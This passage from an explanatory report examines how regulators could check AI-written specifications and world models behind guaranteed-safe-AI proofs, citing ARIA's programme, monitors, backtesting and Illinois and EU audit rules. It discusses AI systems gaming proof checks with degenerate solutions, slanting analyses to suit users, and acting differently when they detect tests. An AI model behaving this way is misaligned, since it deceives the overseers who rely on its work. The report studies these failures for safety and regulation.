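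But a program can pass the checks and still have the wrong rules. When the researchers used a much smaller AI model, every program it wrote passed the checks, but none followed the rules correctly in every case. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that "verified" means only that a program keeps the declared invariants on the trial cases. In the triage example, the invariants might be that no queue has a negative length and no patient disappears. A program in which waiting patients never get worse satisfies both, but a hospital that used it for planning would miss the harm caused by leaving very sick people to wait.

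In the experiment, the researchers could compare each program with the true rules. A hospital doesn't have the true rules, but it could compare the program's predictions with its records of what happened to real patients. If the program predicts 1,000 recorded steps without a mistake, the 3/n rule used for reactors implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.3% per step. Under the bound that Dalrymple and colleagues derived, this establishes only that a guarantee over 1,000 future steps would hold with a probability of at least 5%. Raising that minimum to 99% would take about 300,000 recorded steps without a mistake.

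Records also cover only what people have already tried. An AI system that plans with the program may choose untried actions, and it will tend to pick those for which the program wrongly predicts a good result. Banks face a similar problem when they lend most to the borrowers whose risk their models understate.

### Incompetence, compliance and the pursuit of a score

An AI system might write a misleading document because it can't do the task, because it slants its work toward the answer its user expects, or because its training rewarded a high score. The remedy depends on the cause. A more capable model should make fewer accidental errors, but it might be better at finding assumptions that make the results look good.

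Most of the evidence suggests that the errors come from incompetence. Nobody rewarded the Microsoft tool for doubling the leak limit. Some of the faulty specifications were too strict, which would make it harder for a developer to get a program approved. A system trying to please its user or earn a passing proof should rarely make that error.

A model might copy a bug because it misread the description, because it assumed the user's program was right, or because its training rewarded successful proofs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since every model received the same neutral request.

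Researchers could test whether an AI system fits its analysis to the user's wishes by changing only what the user seems to want, much as Moore and colleagues told half of their auditors that the company had hired them. They could give the system the restaurant bank's default records and ask it to estimate the probability of default. The bank would say in one version of the request that it hoped to hold less capital, in another that it wanted to be cautious, and in a third it would state no preference. If the system chose the 10-year history far more often in the first version, the user's wishes would be the likely cause. The studies of specifications and reactor documents didn't vary the user's wishes, so they can't show whether AI systems choose an analysis to suit the client.

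The empty list is the best sign here of a system pursuing a score. The specification file also contained an example of the correct output, a sorted list of six numbers, so the intended result wasn't hard to guess. But this is a single case, and the model may have overlooked the example. A benchmark that counts every accepted proof would record the empty list as a success, so a model's score can depend heavily on whether graders look for such solutions and exclude them.

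A developer could also game the result with an AI system that has no preference, by asking for several specifications and keeping one that passes. The football league did something similar when it hired several teams and published only the report it liked best. With GPT-5.5, a wrong program's chance of passing would rise from 3.7% with one attempt to 31% with ten if the attempts were independent, and by less if they tended to fail for the same reasons.

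## Which checks could be applied to a world model written by an AI

A developer can ask an AI for ten world models and keep the one that lets its system pass, as it can with specifications. The proof will be valid even if the world model was chosen this way, so a regulator has to check the world model separately. The researchers who propose these proofs have suggested several ways to do this, and most resemble checks that regulators already use on banks, carmakers and reactor operators.

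### How the proponents would validate a world model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme on the idea since 2024. In the original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), several AI models propose changes to the world model, drawing on conversations with scientists, published papers and data. A version control system records every change, and people review each one. Another AI system then searches for a proof that the controller is safe, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The guarantee can be no better than the world model, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the model. The AI systems therefore have to write it in a language people can read.

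Dalrymple and colleagues set a different test for each level of world model. At level 2, people check whether the AI system's work gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. Level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. A developer can use different levels for different parts of a model, for instance a higher level for a machine's sensors than for the people around it.

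The model should also err towards caution by including everything that could happen. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a virus. A laboratory could check whether any of the virus's proteins would help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make it if so, rather than simulate its effects on a whole human body. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but if the biology is right, no dangerous virus would pass the check.

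Caution is harder to define for one of the specifications in Dalrymple's plan, because a world model that exaggerates every danger could make the AI system look safer. The specification requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The model therefore has to estimate what happens if the system acts and what happens if it does nothing, and the second estimate works like a carbon project's baseline. If the model wrongly predicts that a blackout would have hurt the same people anyway, their injuries don't count against the system.

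After deployment, a monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup controller if they disagreed. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover control over the next two steps. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues is 99.8% for two steps, compared with 37% for a thousand. Shorter proofs give the monitor a chance to catch an error early, if the error shows up in the measurements in time and the backup doesn't share it. They don't make errors rarer over the thousand steps.

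According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme has since stopped funding specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly, and has put more effort into tools. Dalrymple argues there that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of the proof, but the checker takes the specification and the world model as given, so an AI system could still game those.

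Ammann's new version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026) recognises that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. It lists as an open question how far people can rely on AI systems in this work.

### The main objections

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't crash the software that landed a rover on Mars in 2021. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof didn't cover the rest. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

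Ammann's virus example partly answers this, because a cautious model can leave out most of the body. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. In an online reply to Ammann, he doubted that anyone could build a cautious model that was still useful and asked for a demonstration.

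He also said that a runtime monitor would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. His doubt about usefulness is more serious. A model in which tomorrow's electricity demand could be anywhere from 20 to 60 gigawatts (GW) is very likely to be right, but a grid operator who prepares for 60 GW every day wastes a lot of money. A range of 30 to 45 GW is cheaper to prepare for and makes proofs easier, but the model would be wrong if a cold spell pushed demand to 48 GW.

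Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. The best evidence so far comes from software. Ammann's 2026 plan cites an American military programme in which formally verified software, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. These tests show that the method can protect a computer, but they didn't test whether anyone can model a national grid well enough for the method to work there.

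### Seven checks and what they need

The table applies the checks from other fields to an AI system that uses a world model written by another AI system to decide which power stations run.

| Check | What it needs | Does an AI-written world model offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backtesting | Frequent outcomes, stable conditions and records the author can't alter | Yes for ordinary days, no for rare disasters |
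| Field measurement | Something outsiders can measure during use | Often, but only for situations that have occurred |
| Second model | An author who doesn't share the first one's mistakes | Cheap to obtain, but independence is doubtful |
| Prescribed pessimistic assumptions | A regulator who knows which choices matter and which direction is safe | In familiar engineering, less so elsewhere |
| Floors that ignore the model | A simple limit that anyone can check | Yes, at the cost of some useful actions |
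| Expert inspection | A readable model, enough experts and enough time | Readable if the regulator insists, but perhaps too long |
| Checkers the author neither picks nor pays | Competent reviewers, separate funding and a way to score them | Yes, if lawmakers arrange it |

#### Backtesting and the three million hours

The grid model makes forecasts every hour, so within a year a regulator could compare thousands of them with what actually happened. This would show how well the model predicts ordinary days, much as the traffic-light test does for trading models.

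Suppose the developer also claims that the system will cause at most one catastrophe per million operating hours. Under the 3/n rule used for reactors, the regulator needs about three million hours without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the claim is true. One copy of the system would take 342 years to run that long. No reactor operator could accumulate hours much faster, but a thousand copies running day and night would supply 24,000 hours a day and finish in 125 days.

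The result is valid only if test conditions match real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, so an earlier safety record would no longer apply. Since nobody would let a thousand untested systems run real grids, most of the test hours would have to come from a simulator, which is itself a world model. If the same AI system wrote the simulator, the test could repeat that system's mistakes.

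The copies must also fail independently. If the danger is a cold spell that comes once in ten years, a 125-day test on one country's weather has about a 3% chance of including one, however many copies take part. In the worst case, all the copies face the same conditions and respond identically, so the test provides no more evidence than running one system for 125 days, or 3,000 hours. That supports a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours, a thousand times weaker than the claim.

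#### Measurements in the field

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without access to the company. Outsiders can similarly record a grid's frequency and power cuts. The proposed monitor would continuously compare such measurements with the model's predictions. If the developer runs the monitor, the regulator will need a second source of readings, as regulators do for cars' fuel meters.

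*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that AI systems learn from data, says that good predictions on average are not enough, because planners tend to pick the actions that a model is too optimistic about. The grid model could be right about 999 of 1,000 possible actions and wrong about the one that the controller prefers. A regulator should therefore compare predictions with results for the actions that the controller chose.

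Ammann's 2026 plan raises another difficulty: a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of it. Volkswagen's laboratory tests had a similar problem, because their results didn't match the cars' emissions on the road.

#### A second model

A regulator could ask another AI system to model the same grid for very little money, whereas England's health service has to pay university groups for weeks of work. The regulator could then search for the situations where the two models disagree most and send those to experts.

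The method fails where both models are wrong in the same way, for example because both AI systems learned from the same faulty textbook. A few shared failures can cancel much of the benefit of having two models, as they can with a reactor's backup generators. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors conclude that a model used to evaluate a system is valuable only if it is independent enough of that system. Having a different company's AI system write the second model would help somewhat, though companies train on much of the same public text. A model by engineers who haven't seen the AI system's version would probably be more independent.

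#### Prescribed assumptions and floors

The regulator could make the most uncertain modeling choices itself, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with emergency cooling. For a world model, it could prescribe a range instead of a single value. If aviation regulators had required Boeing's assessment to hold for every pilot reaction time up to ten seconds, Boeing couldn't have relied on a reaction time of four seconds. Prescribing the range would also prevent an AI system from narrowing it to make a proof easier.

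But the regulator has to know which choices matter. Reactor specialists had argued about cooling for years before anyone wrote the rule. For an AI system that manages a new kind of market, nobody may know which assumption is dangerous, or even which value for it would be cautious.

A floor works without that knowledge. The regulator could require the grid to keep at least 3 GW of spare capacity, even if 1 GW would be enough according to the model. It could also forbid the controller to disconnect hospitals. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, suggests a similar rule under which machines that make DNA would produce only sequences on an approved list. Nobody would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Like the banks' output floor, such limits reduce the gain from an optimistic model but also block some safe actions.

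#### Inspection and independent checkers

Dalrymple's plan depends most on inspection, and AI systems make inspection harder by writing so much. If an expert can check 100 lines an hour, a model of 50,000 lines takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The AI system could replace the model the next day. Version control lets reviewers concentrate on what changed, but a small change may affect the whole model.

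Inspectors can read the assumptions in a formal model, but the model will omit any danger its author never considered, such as an earthquake. Inspectors should therefore write their own list of dangers before they read the model.

Regulators could assign reviewers at random and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial, even when an AI wrote the model. Scoring the reviewers is harder, as it is for reviewers of offset baselines, but a regulator could plant known errors in some of the models and pay reviewers for the errors they find.

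### How an AI author differs from a human one

An AI system can try thousands of versions of a model before a deadline, while human modellers can try only a few. If a faulty model has a 1% chance of passing the regulator's tests by luck, at least one of 500 independent faulty models will almost certainly pass. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping some test data secret and requiring the developer to report every attempt.

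Fines also work differently when an AI system writes the world model. They can deter the developer, but the AI system has no money to lose, and the developer may not know that the model is slanted. In a reply to critics, Ammann argues on related grounds against fully automating world models, because it would expose people to any mistakes or hidden aims of the AI system that writes the models.

In other ways an AI author is easier to investigate. JPMorgan's staff could keep a subject out of their e-mails, but an AI developer can automatically log every draft and instruction, and a regulator can require the developer to keep the logs. The logs would show whether anyone asked for a lower estimate, though they might not show why the AI made a particular choice.

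A regulator can also rerun an AI author, which may be the greatest advantage of having one. When a storage-tank operator files a single low estimate, nobody can tell whether it chose lenient options on purpose. If an AI wrote the model, the regulator could give the same system the same data 100 times, with a neutral request, and see how much the estimates vary. If the filed estimate had been produced the same way, it would be lower than all 100 only about 1% of the time.

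This check works only if the developer hands over the same version of the system and the original instructions, and the system behaves normally during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system might recognise features that occur only in tests and then act differently, as Volkswagen's engine software did. If the system is biased even when the request is neutral, the filed estimate will look typical despite being biased.

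### Who checks AI developers' risk reports now

AI developers currently support their safety claims mainly with tests and written arguments, not with proofs about a world model. Some present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and they usually write it themselves. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, and judged the risk very low. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the argument.

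Illinois has gone furthest among American states in requiring outside review. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that SB 315, the state's new law, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and the developer must provide unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

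These terms are stricter than a ban on bribes, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. Gujarat's old rules had the same weakness.

The law firms describe the audit's purpose differently. Crowell & Moring says the auditor examines the model's risks and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on developers' safety frameworks. Under that wording, if a developer promises in its framework that two employees will review each risk estimate, the auditor has to confirm that they did, but not that the estimate is right. The developer still assesses catastrophic risks itself and publishes a summary, which must state how much outside evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

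Neither California nor New York required independent audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though California passed further AI laws that September. The Illinois law also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems inside the company. This could matter as much as the audit, because employees may know about estimates the company chose not to file. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

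The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Developers who sign it write a safety report on each of their most capable models and send it to the EU's AI Office. They must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer again chooses the evaluators, but under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk, so the power works more like an official inquiry than a yearly audit.
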